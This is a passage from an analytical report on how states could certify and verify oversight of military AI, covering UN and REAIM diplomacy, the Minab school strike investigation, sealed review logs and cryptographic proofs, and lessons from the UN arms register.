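The UN comes closer to a filing system, because states send it documents. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which asked the secretary-general to collect states' views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. Member states made 31 submissions, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. A similar request about lethal autonomous weapons had drawn submissions from 73 states. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states have more developed positions on such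 weapons, or more capacity to address them.

Even if all 31 submissions came from endorsers of the Political Declaration, nearly half of the endorsers sent nothing. This is weak evidence of how those states supervise their AI, since there was no penalty for not submitting and a small foreign ministry may not have had time to prepare a submission. It does suggest that many states would not take part in a voluntary certificate scheme.

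The resolution also asked for views on opportunities and challenges rather than facts about oversight. A state could write at length about the danger of rushed targeting decisions without naming the office that reviews its own targeting software. Secretary-General António Guterres's report of June 2025 summarised the submissions without evaluating them. It listed transparency and confidence-building measures among the states' priorities for future talks, and Guterres encouraged states to develop such measures regionally.

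The next resolution, 80/58, passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but voted against this one. Its delegation warned of a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under centralised control (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution was much more modest, providing for a three-day meeting and a "written factual summary", according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, and imposing no duty to report anything.

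The meeting took place in Geneva in June 2026 without the United States. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, but did not reach consensus. Just Security found that most states wanted a permanent UN process, and several wanted it to focus on specific topics such as confidence-building measures. Russia attended and said it would accept a consensus-based dialogue, which would let it block any reporting duty it opposed.

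In October, ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the UN was launching a new initiative on the subject. Its importance for certification will depend mainly on whether the UN asks states to report regularly on their own oversight or only to submit more opinions.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also include companies and researchers. The Political Declaration was introduced at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The second was in Seoul in 2024 and the third in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026. Kenya will host the fourth in Nairobi in April 2027.

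Counts of support for the A Coruña declaration differ because states kept joining. At the summit, 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Three weeks later RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, counted 40. The official list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now has 45 names, including Britain, Australia, Ukraine and Pakistan, but not the United States or China.

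More countries had endorsed the earlier outcomes, with more than 50 doing so in The Hague and more than 60 in Seoul. The United States supported the Seoul outcome. As Just Security observed, the Seoul text had little detail on how to carry out its actions, and the organisers planned to concentrate on implementation in the next one. The change of policy in Washington explains the American absence at least as well as a more demanding text does, and some smaller states may simply have been slow to sign.

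The A Coruña text is the more useful of the two for drafting a certificate. It calls for legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, and for audit trails with "mechanisms for incident reporting and lessons learned", according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It also encourages states to share information on their national oversight arrangements, which is almost exactly what a certificate would contain. However, this applies only "where consistent with national security", a condition each government will interpret for itself.

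### Does endorsement change anything?

Some states think the many diplomatic initiatives on military AI have failed to produce meaningful outcomes while the technology keeps advancing. The British case gives this criticism some support. The Ministry of Defence published its ethical principles for AI in June 2022, eight months before the Political Declaration appeared, and its officials described the directive JSP 936 as a way to implement them. Britain might well have written the same directive without the Political Declaration.

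Endorsement is also cheap talk, and refusal is hardly more informative, since a government may stay away simply because it dislikes an American-led text.

The main reply is that states need shared terms and practices before anyone can check compliance. Steene and Jenks call the Political Declaration "an important first step, but still only a first step". An inspector with full access to a ministry's files could not decide whether senior oversight was "appropriate" if the two governments had never discussed what the word required.

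Talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons illustrate this difficulty. After more than ten years, states still disagree about which functions make a weapon autonomous. According to Bruun and colleagues, India, Japan and Singapore want the term to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, and worry that leaving out "identify" would bring in guided missiles. Britain, Switzerland and others think that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding the word could make the category too narrow.

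Suppose a state has 10 types of weapon that identify, select and engage targets, and 30 types of missile that select and engage targets but, on the first group's view, do not identify them. It could honestly certify that it has 10 types of autonomous weapon under one definition or 40 under the other. Britain, Japan and Singapore all endorsed the Political Declaration, so their endorsement did not settle which definition to use.

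The reply is therefore right about the order of work, but the Political Declaration has done only a little of that work. It describes AI and autonomy as open to "a range of interpretations" and leaves the details to later discussions, which the United States has stopped leading. Without waiting for those discussions to resume, a ministry can define "autonomous" in its own certificate and list the borderline systems it has left out. A rival that prefers the other definition can then do its own count.

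## Evidence that shows oversight without showing capabilities

A ministry that wants a rival to believe its certificate could attach evidence, such as the test results for a new drone. But results that show how carefully the ministry tested the drone also show where it fails, perhaps in fog or when someone jams its radio link, and the rival could use those weaknesses to plan an attack.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. They model two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other watches. The watching state needs enough access to probably catch any cheating, but the access must not reveal so much that this state would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the agreement.

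In the ministry's example, a detection chance of about 0.45 was enough to raise the rival's confidence to 0.90. If any access giving the rival more than a 0.30 chance would also expose weaknesses the ministry needs to hide, the two states cannot reach a deal, although both would prefer one. If a less revealing method of checking raised the ministry's limit to 0.60, any access giving a detection chance from 0.45 to 0.60 would suit both.

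The problem disappears if access gives away nothing of military value. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement is then always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because the watching state can look as closely as it likes. Access is unnecessary if the watching state can already see enough from outside. The naval treaties between the world wars limited battleships without any inspection, because spies and newspapers would almost certainly notice a ship that took years to build. Britain resisted inspection of its other forces in the same period, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks had fallen.

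Outsiders can badly misread a refusal. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to enter them. But he also lived there, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. An honest ministry might likewise refuse an analyst's request for test files.

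The trade-off is worse when a weapon is small, quick to produce or hard to tell from civilian goods, and when it is close to other secrets. Military AI usually has all of these features. It also has civilian value, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which states want to curb costly military competition without limiting useful civilian technology. A ministry can show its oversight more easily than its software because some of the paperwork reveals little about the weapon. For example, an enemy would learn little from the date of a review, but may learn a lot from a reviewer's reasons for hesitating.

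The United States and the Soviet Union found a way to check compliance with their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles while protecting information about other missiles. Washington first proposed inspections of missile sites at any time and in any place, then decided that it could not accept its own proposal. It later devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Both sides accepted the risk that some cheating might go undetected. A ministry similarly needs to show that its reviews took place without revealing everything in them.

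### Nine kinds of evidence

The table lists the main kinds of evidence, roughly from least to most intrusive. The last two may reveal less than a demonstration does, but they require a military to connect its records or computers to a system that outsiders trust.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it gives away | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules and review procedures | A procedure exists | Almost nothing | That anyone follows it |
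| Counts of reviews, refusals and waivers | Officials use the procedure and sometimes refuse | The rough pace of new programmes | How many systems skipped it |
| Test standards and summary results | Someone tested the system against a known standard | Some idea of its reliability | That the tests resembled war |
| Incident reports | The state notices failures and investigates them | Weaknesses, and sometimes operations | How many incidents it left out |
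| Findings of auditors, courts or legislatures | Someone outside the ministry has looked | Gaps in staffing and procedure | Anything the outsiders could not see |
| Demonstrations to observers | One system behaved as described on one day | Its performance in those conditions | That other copies or later versions behave the same way |
| Sealed records opened after an incident | The file is older than the incident and has not changed | The details of one case | That the file was true to begin with |
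| Cryptographic commitments and proofs | Hidden records are fixed, or satisfy a stated rule | Little beyond the rule and the number of records | That the records are true |
| Attestations from computer chips | A particular chip ran particular software | Something about the scale of computing | What other chips did |

A test standard is usually safe to publish, because it describes what a drone must do and not how often it fails. Boulanin argues in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that the cost of legal weapons reviews gives states a strong incentive to share information about them. Summary results reveal more, though a ministry can limit this by reporting only whether the drone passed. It should still give the number of trials, because passing every trial may mean very little if there were only a few. A drone that fails one time in ten would pass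 all of 10 trials about 35% of the time, and all of 30 trials about 4% of the time.

Outside auditors probably provide the most assurance about oversight while revealing the least about capabilities. GAO's audit of the Pentagon's Responsible AI staffing gave rivals definite information about American oversight without exposing any weapon's weak points. Court judgments and legislative hearings can do the same. But few states give outsiders the freedom to do this work, and auditors depend heavily on what officials wrote down.

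The US Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require autonomous weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also set criteria for testing and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A Senate committee approved the draft in June 2026, but the House version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang described the Senate text's path to final passage as uncertain.

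A demonstration can show foreign officers that a drone turns back on command, but not that it will still do so after the next software update. Demonstrations also tend to show capabilities rather than oversight. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* notes that government and industry have shared videos of the capabilities of Maven, the Pentagon's AI-supported targeting platform. A rival judging oversight would learn more from seeing what happens when an officer rejects one of the platform's suggestions.

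### Incident reports and the Minab school

A ministry has little reason to invent its own failures, so its incident reports ought to be convincing. But the ministry decides when to publish them and what to include, which can be a problem even when the incident is known worldwide.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified by name at least 157 people who were killed, including 123 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with help from Maven.

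American officials spoke quite openly about AI in the campaign as a whole. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools". Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose the weapons.

Defense officials released almost nothing about any role AI played in the strike on the school. When journalists asked whether AI had been involved, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment during the investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target (Air Force Times) and whether a human had verified the target (Reader Supported News, *Pentagon*).

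Central Command received the investigation's findings in April, according to KEYT, an American broadcaster. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. On 26 November, after the elections, O'Connor wrote that the findings were still unreleased.

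Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from unnamed sources:

- Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, according to The New York Times (2026). The newspaper added that Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.
- Three sources told CNN that officers ignored repeated warnings to check outdated intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings appeared inside the targeting platform itself, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
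- Years earlier, an analyst had noticed changes at the site, but the note went astray between systems that did not communicate, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder.
- Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, as the headline indicates.

In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The mission rejected the explanation that an attack on the neighbouring military base had hit the school by accident (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). That finding is compatible with the leaks about old intelligence, because the school had once stood inside the base's perimeter and officers could have aimed at the building while wrongly believing it was still military.

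The leaks point more towards neglected checks than towards a model that mistook a school for a barracks. But human and machine error may not be clearly separable here, since software could have proposed the target from old data and an officer could then have trusted it too much. None of these accounts establishes whether Maven proposed the school or whether anyone verified the target, and a rival would need to know both to tell which safeguard failed.

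Some of the secrecy is reasonable. An official quoted by KEYT said the delay was needed to look further into failures that went back years, and a full report might expose intelligence sources. It is harder to see what an enemy would gain from learning only whether a person checked the target. The military has also been more open before. After earlier strikes in Iraq, Central Command's chief technology officer said machine learning had helped identify the targets, which Airwars describes as the first such public declaration about individual strikes.

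A ministry that certified only that it "investigates every serious incident" could have kept its word about Minab without releasing anything. A more useful certificate would commit the ministry to answering a fixed set of questions within a set time, such as 90 days. The questions might be whether software proposed or ranked the target, whether an officer checked it, how old the newest image was, and whether anyone dismissed a warning.

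### Sealing a record before anyone needs it

Even a prompt answer is weak evidence if the ministry could have rewritten its files after the incident. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to prevent this. They thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous mode, so they suggested sealing a record of each attack that could later show whether a human had ordered it. A ministry could seal its review files in much the same way, using a tamper-evident log:

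1. The review office records its decision. It saves the test report, the legal opinion, the decision and the signatures in one file, together with a long random number.
2. A program computes the file's hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single comma would produce a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash. The random number stops a rival from guessing likely contents and hashing each guess until one matches.
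3. The ministry deposits the hash with an outside body, which adds the date. Each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, so the ministry cannot quietly remove or reorder old entries.
4. After an accident two years later, the ministry hands over the file for one entry. The outside body hashes it again. If the result matches the deposited hash, the file has not changed since the ministry sealed it.

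The ministry can also reveal part of a file. Suppose it hashes each of 1,024 pages with its own random number, combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and deposits that last hash. It can later prove that a particular page belongs to the file by showing only that page, its random number and ten other hashes.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could ease the trade-off, but warn that a state may expect its rival to penetrate that body. A body that holds only hashes has very little to leak. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief would find nothing but "strings of gibberish". The timing of deposits could still reveal something, for example if 60 arrived in the week before an offensive. The ministry could instead deposit one combined hash every Friday, whether or not it had reviewed anything, but outsiders could then no longer count the reviews.

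Gubrud and Altmann's own design is more intrusive. The operator's console would carry a "glass box", so called because its hardware and software would be open to examination. For each attack, the box would record the time of the order and a hash of the evidence, which could include what the operator saw and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. Another box, on the weapon, would record the time of firing. If that time was earlier than the time of the order, the order did not cause the attack.

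Inspectors would have to visit regularly to collect the hashes and check the boxes. Gubrud and Altmann's related article, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, also calls for routine inspections of the places where such weapons are made, stored and used, so their log supplements inspection. A log of review files needs fewer visits because the ministry can send in the hashes itself, but it proves less about what happens in combat.

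At Minab, a sealed log of the targeting process could have shown when a warning appeared and whether anyone dismissed it. The Pentagon could have released those entries without revealing how Maven ranks targets. It could also have refused, because sealing a log does not give anyone the power to demand its contents. A certificate would therefore have to specify who can request an entry and how soon the ministry must answer. A refusal would then be more informative than ordinary silence, because everyone would know the record existed.

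A sealed file may still have been false when it was sealed. A ministry could even seal two files on the same drone, one approving it and one refusing it, and later open whichever was more convenient. Numbering each system and allowing only one entry for each review makes this much harder, but only for systems the ministry has numbered.

### Proofs and chips

Cryptographers call a hash deposited in this way a commitment, because it fixes a record without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof can also show that the hidden record satisfies a rule. The ministry could prove that every sealed file contains a valid signature from a senior official and a test score above the pass mark, without revealing any name or score. The proof would not show that the official had read the file or that the score was honest.

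Much of this technology is already in use. Web browsers rely on tamper-evident logs to help catch fraudulent website certificates, and some cryptocurrencies use zero-knowledge proofs. Researchers have also built such proofs for neural networks, although producing one takes far more computing than running the network. However, Gubrud and Altmann described the glass box as only a "conceptual sketch". No military is publicly known to have used any of these tools to show a rival how it reviews its weapons.

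Some AI chips for data centres can already produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software they are running, which lets a customer check a rented machine. Using attestations between rival states has only been proposed, and would be harder because the state under suspicion owns the chip and can take it apart. A chip that resists ordinary hackers may not withstand a government with billions of dollars to spend on evasion. The state checking the attestation would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

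Much of the 2025 and 2026 research on verifying AI agreements, such as *Verification for International AI Governance*, concerns large-scale computing. Its methods could support a certificate's claims about the size of training runs, but they are less suited to claims about oversight. An attestation might show that a computer was running the approved version of a targeting program, but not whether an officer examined the program's suggestions. It also cannot rule out the use of other computers.

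### Forty reviews out of how many?

Suppose the ministry's next certificate accurately reports 40 reviews of autonomous weapons in the past year, 6 of which ended in refusal, and 3 other systems for which officials waived the review.

The analyst in the rival capital can conclude from these figures that the review office did some work and that the procedure is not purely a formality, since officials refused approval in 15% of their reviews. If the following year's figures are 60 reviews and 3 refusals, the refusal rate will have fallen to 5%. The weapons might have been better or the reviewers laxer, but the analyst would at least know to ask which.

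Some of the uncertainty is about what is being counted. Under a two-stage procedure like that of Directive 3000.09, 40 reviews might cover 40 weapons or as few as 20. The 6 refusals might all be for the same drone. A ministry can remove these doubts by reporting the number of systems as well as the number of reviews.

A much larger gap is that the analyst does not know how many systems should have gone through review. The table is based on the assumption that each review covered a different system.

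| Systems that needed review | Reviewed | Waived | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 40 (93%) | 3 (7%) | 0 |
| 100 | 40 (40%) | 3 (3%) | 57 (57%) |
| 400 | 40 (10%) | 3 (under 1%) | 357 (89%) |

The ministry could truthfully file the same certificate in all three cases. Evidence about the systems in a record cannot show that the record includes every system, which is the completeness problem.

The low number of waivers is especially easy to misread. There may be only three because the ministry is strict, or because some units ignore the review and never ask for a waiver. A crackdown on those units could improve oversight while raising the number of waivers. American law already requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers, and those notices have the same limitation. The analyst also cannot apply the 15% refusal rate to unreviewed systems, because developers may have held back the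 weapons most likely to fail.

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for some autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. The directive was then more than six years old. The count of zero might have meant that the United States was building no such weapons, that all of them were exempt, or that officials were reading the definition narrowly.

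Better cryptography would not reveal a system that has no file. A proof about 40 sealed files covers only those files, and a chip can attest only to its own work. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would require states to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty body, so it would miss any weapon a state did not register. Asking the ministry for a total helps only a little, since a ministry with 57 unreviewed systems can claim to have 43 in all. But a rival could disprove that total by finding one more system.

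A list compiled by outsiders is much better. After The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran, Admiral Cooper denied that American munitions were involved in any of the 38 cases other than Minab, according to Airwars (2026). Cooper may be wrong about some of them, but other people can test his denial case by case because journalists compiled the list.

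A rival could apply the same idea to weapons. The ministry would seal a register of all its autonomous systems and deposit the hash. The rival would later name systems it had discovered itself, and the ministry would open the matching entries. If the register omitted half of all systems, ten systems found at random would all be on it only about 0.1% of the time. If it omitted a tenth, all ten would be on it about 35% of the time, and the rival would need to find 29 to bring that chance below 5%.

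In practice the rival will not find systems at random, because it is least likely to find those the ministry hides best. Naming a system also reveals to the ministry what the rival's intelligence services have seen. The method is therefore better at catching careless omissions than deliberate concealment.

The ministry can partly avoid the problem by making a narrower claim about things that outsiders can count. "We reviewed all 12 of our uncrewed warships longer than 30 metres" covers far fewer weapons than "we reviewed 40 autonomous systems", but a rival with satellites can check the total, as the naval powers of the 1920s could count each other's battleships. If the rival finds only 12, it no longer has to wonder whether the ministry left any out, though it still has to decide whether to trust the reviews.

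## Filing annual returns: the UN arms register and military spending reports

Since 1993, governments have sent the United Nations yearly counts of the tanks, warships and other large weapons they buy and sell. Filing is voluntary, and no inspectors visit. The ministry's January certificate would work much the same way, so the history of these returns gives some idea of how many states would file one and what a rival could do with it.

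### What states report about weapons

The League of Nations debated a similar system in the 1920s, but governments agreed on one only after the Gulf War of 1990–91 convinced them that a build-up of advanced weapons could help cause a conflict (Wezeman, George and Wezeman, *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia*, 2024). In December 1991 the General Assembly created the UN Register of Conventional Arms by 150 votes to none, with two abstentions. Its main aim is to prevent "excessive and destabilizing" accumulations of arms.

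The register has seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. The definitions are based on physical characteristics. A battle tank, for example, must weigh at least 16.5 tons and have a gun with a calibre of at least 75 millimetres. States can also report small arms, and the UN now strongly encourages them to do so.

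By 31 May each year, exporting countries report how many items in each category they sent to each country in the previous calendar year, and importing countries report how many they received from each. A country that bought 10 tanks of one type and 15 of another from the same seller need only write "25", although many states list the types in a remarks column.

The rules are looser for weapons that a state already holds or buys from its own factories. The General Assembly invites only states "in a position to do so" to report these. Wezeman and Wezeman report in *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures* that, of the 70 states that filed for 2022, 12 described their holdings and 4 their domestic purchases. As a result, a country that imports its fighter aircraft usually discloses more than a country that builds them.

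A state that traded nothing can file a "nil" return, which it can now make valid for three years. In a review for the United Nations (2016), government experts considered nil returns as important for building trust as returns that list weapons. Without them, an analyst can't tell a state that traded nothing from one that did not reply. A certificate scheme would need nil returns for the same reason, to let a state record that it has no autonomous weapons.

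### What states report about spending

The UN Report on Military Expenditures is older than the arms register. It dates from 1980 and has a deadline of 30 April. *Military Expenditure*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists four ways to file. The standardized form is a large grid that divides spending by purpose (personnel, operations, procurement and construction, research) and by service. The others are a simplified form, a form for a single total, and a nil report for states with no military spending.

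States choose very different levels of detail. Of the 62 that had filed by July 2025, 23 used the full grid, 23 the simplified form, 7 a single figure, 8 a nil report and Qatar its own format, according to the United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025). Armenia's entire return was one sentence giving a total of about 549 billion drams. Australia filled in the grid and reported A$825 million for "development, testing and evaluation", but the grid has no row for software, so a reader cannot tell how much of that was spent on testing AI.

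The UN's list of nil reports includes Kuwait, which has an army, a navy and an air force. The entry could be a clerical error or result from use of the wrong form. It is probably not an attempt to deceive, since Kuwait's forces are publicly known. But the summary table has no note marking the entry as doubtful. A body that received certificates would need at least one person responsible for calling the ministry about entries like this.

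### Who files

The table shows how many states filed each year. The UN now has 193 members. The counts of spending reports for 2023 and 2024 leave out a few late returns.

| | Arms register | Spending report |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | More than 120, about 2002 | 81, for spending in 2001 |
| Recent low | 41, in 2021 | 30, for one of the years 2017–2021 |
| 2023 | 70 | 64 |
| 2024 | 71 | 57 |
| 2025 | 75 | 62 |

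The register has recovered from its low, but only 39% of members filed in 2025, the latest year counted by UNODA (2026). Many returns also arrive late. Only 40 states had filed by the end of August 2022, which prompted *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), an article from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Another 16 states had filed by the end of that year, bringing the total to 56, so a missing return in August did not necessarily mean that a state had refused to file.

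The large arms exporters usually file, so the register captures about 90% of the volume of the global arms trade, by UNODA's estimate. Wezeman and Wezeman found that of the ten largest exporters in 2018–22, only Russia did not file in 2023. The United States had missed the previous year because of staffing problems and then filed for both years together. Importers file less reliably. Saudi Arabia has never filed, Egypt has filed once, and Pakistan stopped after its return for 2015.

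The biggest military powers are much less willing to report their spending. The United Nations list for 2025 includes France, Germany and Japan but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Britain. The United States, China and Russia accounted for 51% of the world's military spending in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026). The United States last filed for 2015 but publishes its defence budget in far more detail than the UN form requires, so a country's absence from the list is not always a sign of secrecy.

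### Why states stopped filing

Most of the decline in returns to the register came from states that had nothing to report. Nil returns fell from about 60 of 113 (53%) in 2007 to 13 of 52 (25%) in 2012, while all other returns fell only from 53 to 39. The register lost fairly little information about the arms trade, but it became much harder to tell what a missing return meant.

The United Nations experts considered four possible reasons for low participation: the register might not address every region's security concerns, it treated small arms as secondary, it demanded more from importers than from states that make their own weapons, and some governments lacked the staff or procedures to collect the data. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, reported that African states had long complained about small arms and that Arab states stayed away because the register does not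 cover weapons of mass destruction.

The complaint about small arms does not explain the African figures very well. States have been able to report small arms since 2003. African participation peaked that year at 17 returns but had fallen to none by 2015. Seven African states filed in 2023.

Paperwork is a more convincing explanation for smaller states. Officials in South East Asia told Wezeman and colleagues that the UN's request typically comes in February, which leaves them about three months to get several agencies to agree on the figures. Staff turnover and a lack of training make this harder. The same officials did not think the heavier burden on importers undermined the register's purpose. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, which has its own annual report, can now tick a box to let UNODA reuse that report for the register. A certificate scheme could spare small ministries similar work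 by accepting documents already written for their own parliaments.

Diplomatic support did not reliably predict whether a state would file. Of the 163 states that voted for the register in 2011 or 2013, 69 filed nothing between 2011 and 2015. Even among the 96 states that co-sponsored the 2011 resolution, 24 filed nothing in those years. If the roughly 60 endorsers of the Political Declaration on military AI behaved like the states that voted for the register, about 25 of them would send no certificates in the first five years.

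### Comparing the seller's return with the buyer's

The register has one check on its accuracy, which is that the seller and the buyer can both report the same sale. If one state reports sending 20 tanks and the other reports receiving 12, at least one of them has made a mistake or lied, or they counted differently. Anyone can compare the two returns in the UN's database, but neither state has to explain a difference.

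Honest states' reports can differ for several reasons. Wezeman and colleagues note that officials must interpret the definitions themselves, which probably explains some of the mismatches. A ship handed over in December may not reach its new owner until January, so the two states may report it in different years. Licensed production also causes problems. If a buyer assembles 20 aircraft from the seller's parts, no complete aircraft crosses a border, and UNIDIR notes that states do not report such weapons as international transfers.

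The American return for 2022 is incomplete. The United States reported delivering 44 combat aircraft to seven countries, but other public records show that it also delivered at least 12 more to Qatar, 4 to South Korea and 1 to India, according to Wezeman and Wezeman. The true total was therefore at least 61, of which the return left out at least 28%. Concealment is an unlikely explanation, because the deliveries were already public.

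Qatar received 12 of the 17 missing aircraft and filed no return for 2022, so comparing the American return with buyers' returns could not have revealed most of this gap. Researchers found the omission in records outside the register.

This weakness dates back at least to 1997. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Retains Top Spot in Latest UN Conventional Arms Register* found that too few importers had reported for that year to allow much cross-checking, although the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, says 93 states filed that year. As a rough estimate for today, if every exporter filed, importers filed at the overall 2025 rate of 39%, and all importers bought equal amounts, only 39% of transfers would have two returns. The real share could be lower, since several of the largest importers do not file. Recent figures for how often the two returns agree are hard to find.

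No second government reports a country's military spending, but outsiders can estimate it. In 2007 China announced a defence budget of about $45 billion, and DefenceTalk reported that some analysts thought the real figure could be several times that. For 2024, China's announced budget was about 1.67 trillion yuan, or $231 billion, and SIPRI estimated its military spending at $314 billion, 36% more. Much of this gap comes from SIPRI's broader definition, which includes items such as paramilitary forces that the announced budget leaves out. Such an estimate can give a rival reason not to rely on the official figure, but it does not prove that the figure is false.

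### China's nine-year absence

China filed register returns from the beginning but withdrew in November 1998. Deen (1998) reported in *China pulls out of Arms Register over Taiwan* that China would not rejoin unless the United States stopped listing Taiwan among its customers. The United States did not give way at first, and its return for 1998 listed 355 weapons exported to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association.

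China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later explained that "a particular member state" had reported arms sales to "Taiwan province of China" since 1996, contrary to the register's principles. China resumed its returns in 2007, after that state stopped reporting these sales. The ministry's announcement, *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Jiang Yu's Remarks on China's Participation* (2007), also promised annual reports on military spending and stressed the importance China attached to transparency. By the end of 2023, however, China had filed no spending report for any year after 2021.

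China said it objected to the listing of Taiwan as a customer, but it did not claim that the American numbers were wrong. Taiwan could not have confirmed them with its own return, because it is not a UN member and cannot file. In effect, the register gave up accurate information about one buyer to bring back a major exporter. This was probably worthwhile, since American sales to Taiwan are public anyway and China's exports are harder to follow.

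A certificate scheme could run into the same dispute if, say, an American certificate listed a targeting system developed with Taiwan. China's absence is also a caution against reading too much into a sudden refusal to file. China gave a political reason for its refusal and resumed filing when the practice it objected to ended.

### Has the register ever warned of a build-up?

UNODA says the information states provide could serve as an early warning and give diplomats time to act. The reporting schedule makes this difficult, because a tank delivered in January 2025 did not have to appear in a return until 31 May 2026, almost 17 months later. A state that builds its own tanks may never report them.

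It is hard to find a documented case in which a return was the first sign of a dangerous build-up. Governments also hoped that openness would encourage restraint, but reported exports in 1997 were higher than in any of the three previous years, according to the Arms Control Association. This rise is weak evidence against the register, because exports might have risen even more without it.

The register may be more useful for confirming what people already suspect. Wezeman and colleagues note that information on most states' major arms transfers is publicly available from other sources, but a return is official. A government that has reported 25 tanks cannot easily deny them later. A certificate could be useful in the same way if it confirmed something specific, such as the existence of a weapon that a rival had seen only in photographs.

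Some states dislike the prospect of others acting on their returns. Russia told a United Nations committee in 2025 that the register was a key mechanism for identifying destabilizing build-ups. But it was sceptical about widening the register's scope, recalling that others had used it for other purposes, such as arms embargoes. Penalties for false certificates might likewise deter some states from filing.

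### Sixteen years to add armed drones

Expert groups review the register roughly every three years. They began discussing armed drones in 2006, and in 2013 recommended that states report them as combat aircraft or attack helicopters. The 2016 group gave fixed-wing armed drones their own subcategory. In 2022 a group of 20 experts proposed adding drones with rotors to the heading for attack helicopters. It also produced a form for reporting domestic purchases, though reporting them remained voluntary.

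The categories on UNODA's website now include drones and separate them from crewed aircraft, but do not distinguish drones flown by remote control from those that choose their own targets. If a software update let 100 exported remote-controlled drones choose their own targets, neither the seller nor the buyer would have to change the numbers they reported.

In December 2025 the General Assembly decided to adapt the register's scope again, following recommendations in the secretary-general's report that year. The secretary-general's disarmament advisory board is also spending 2026 and 2027 on confidence-building measures and transparency, according to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026). Either process could eventually lead to questions about autonomy. But it took 16 years to deal with armed drones, which people can at least see and count, so a ministry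 should not wait for the register before deciding how to report on software.

### Military AI usually has no second party

When the ministry certifies that it reviewed 40 autonomous weapons, no other government has its own record of those reviews. Exports are an exception because the buyer can report on them too. If the ministry sells 20 drones to an ally, its certificate could give the number sold, the software version, whether the drones can select targets without an operator, and the date of the legal review. The ally could report the same details for the drones it received. If the ministry reported no autonomous mode and the ally reported one, a rival could ask about that specific discrepancy.

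The ally might also be able to add its own evidence. Article 36 applies to weapons that a state acquires from abroad, so a buyer that is party to the protocol must do its own legal review. Two reviews by different lawyers are better evidence than one, although the buyer may depend on the seller for test results.

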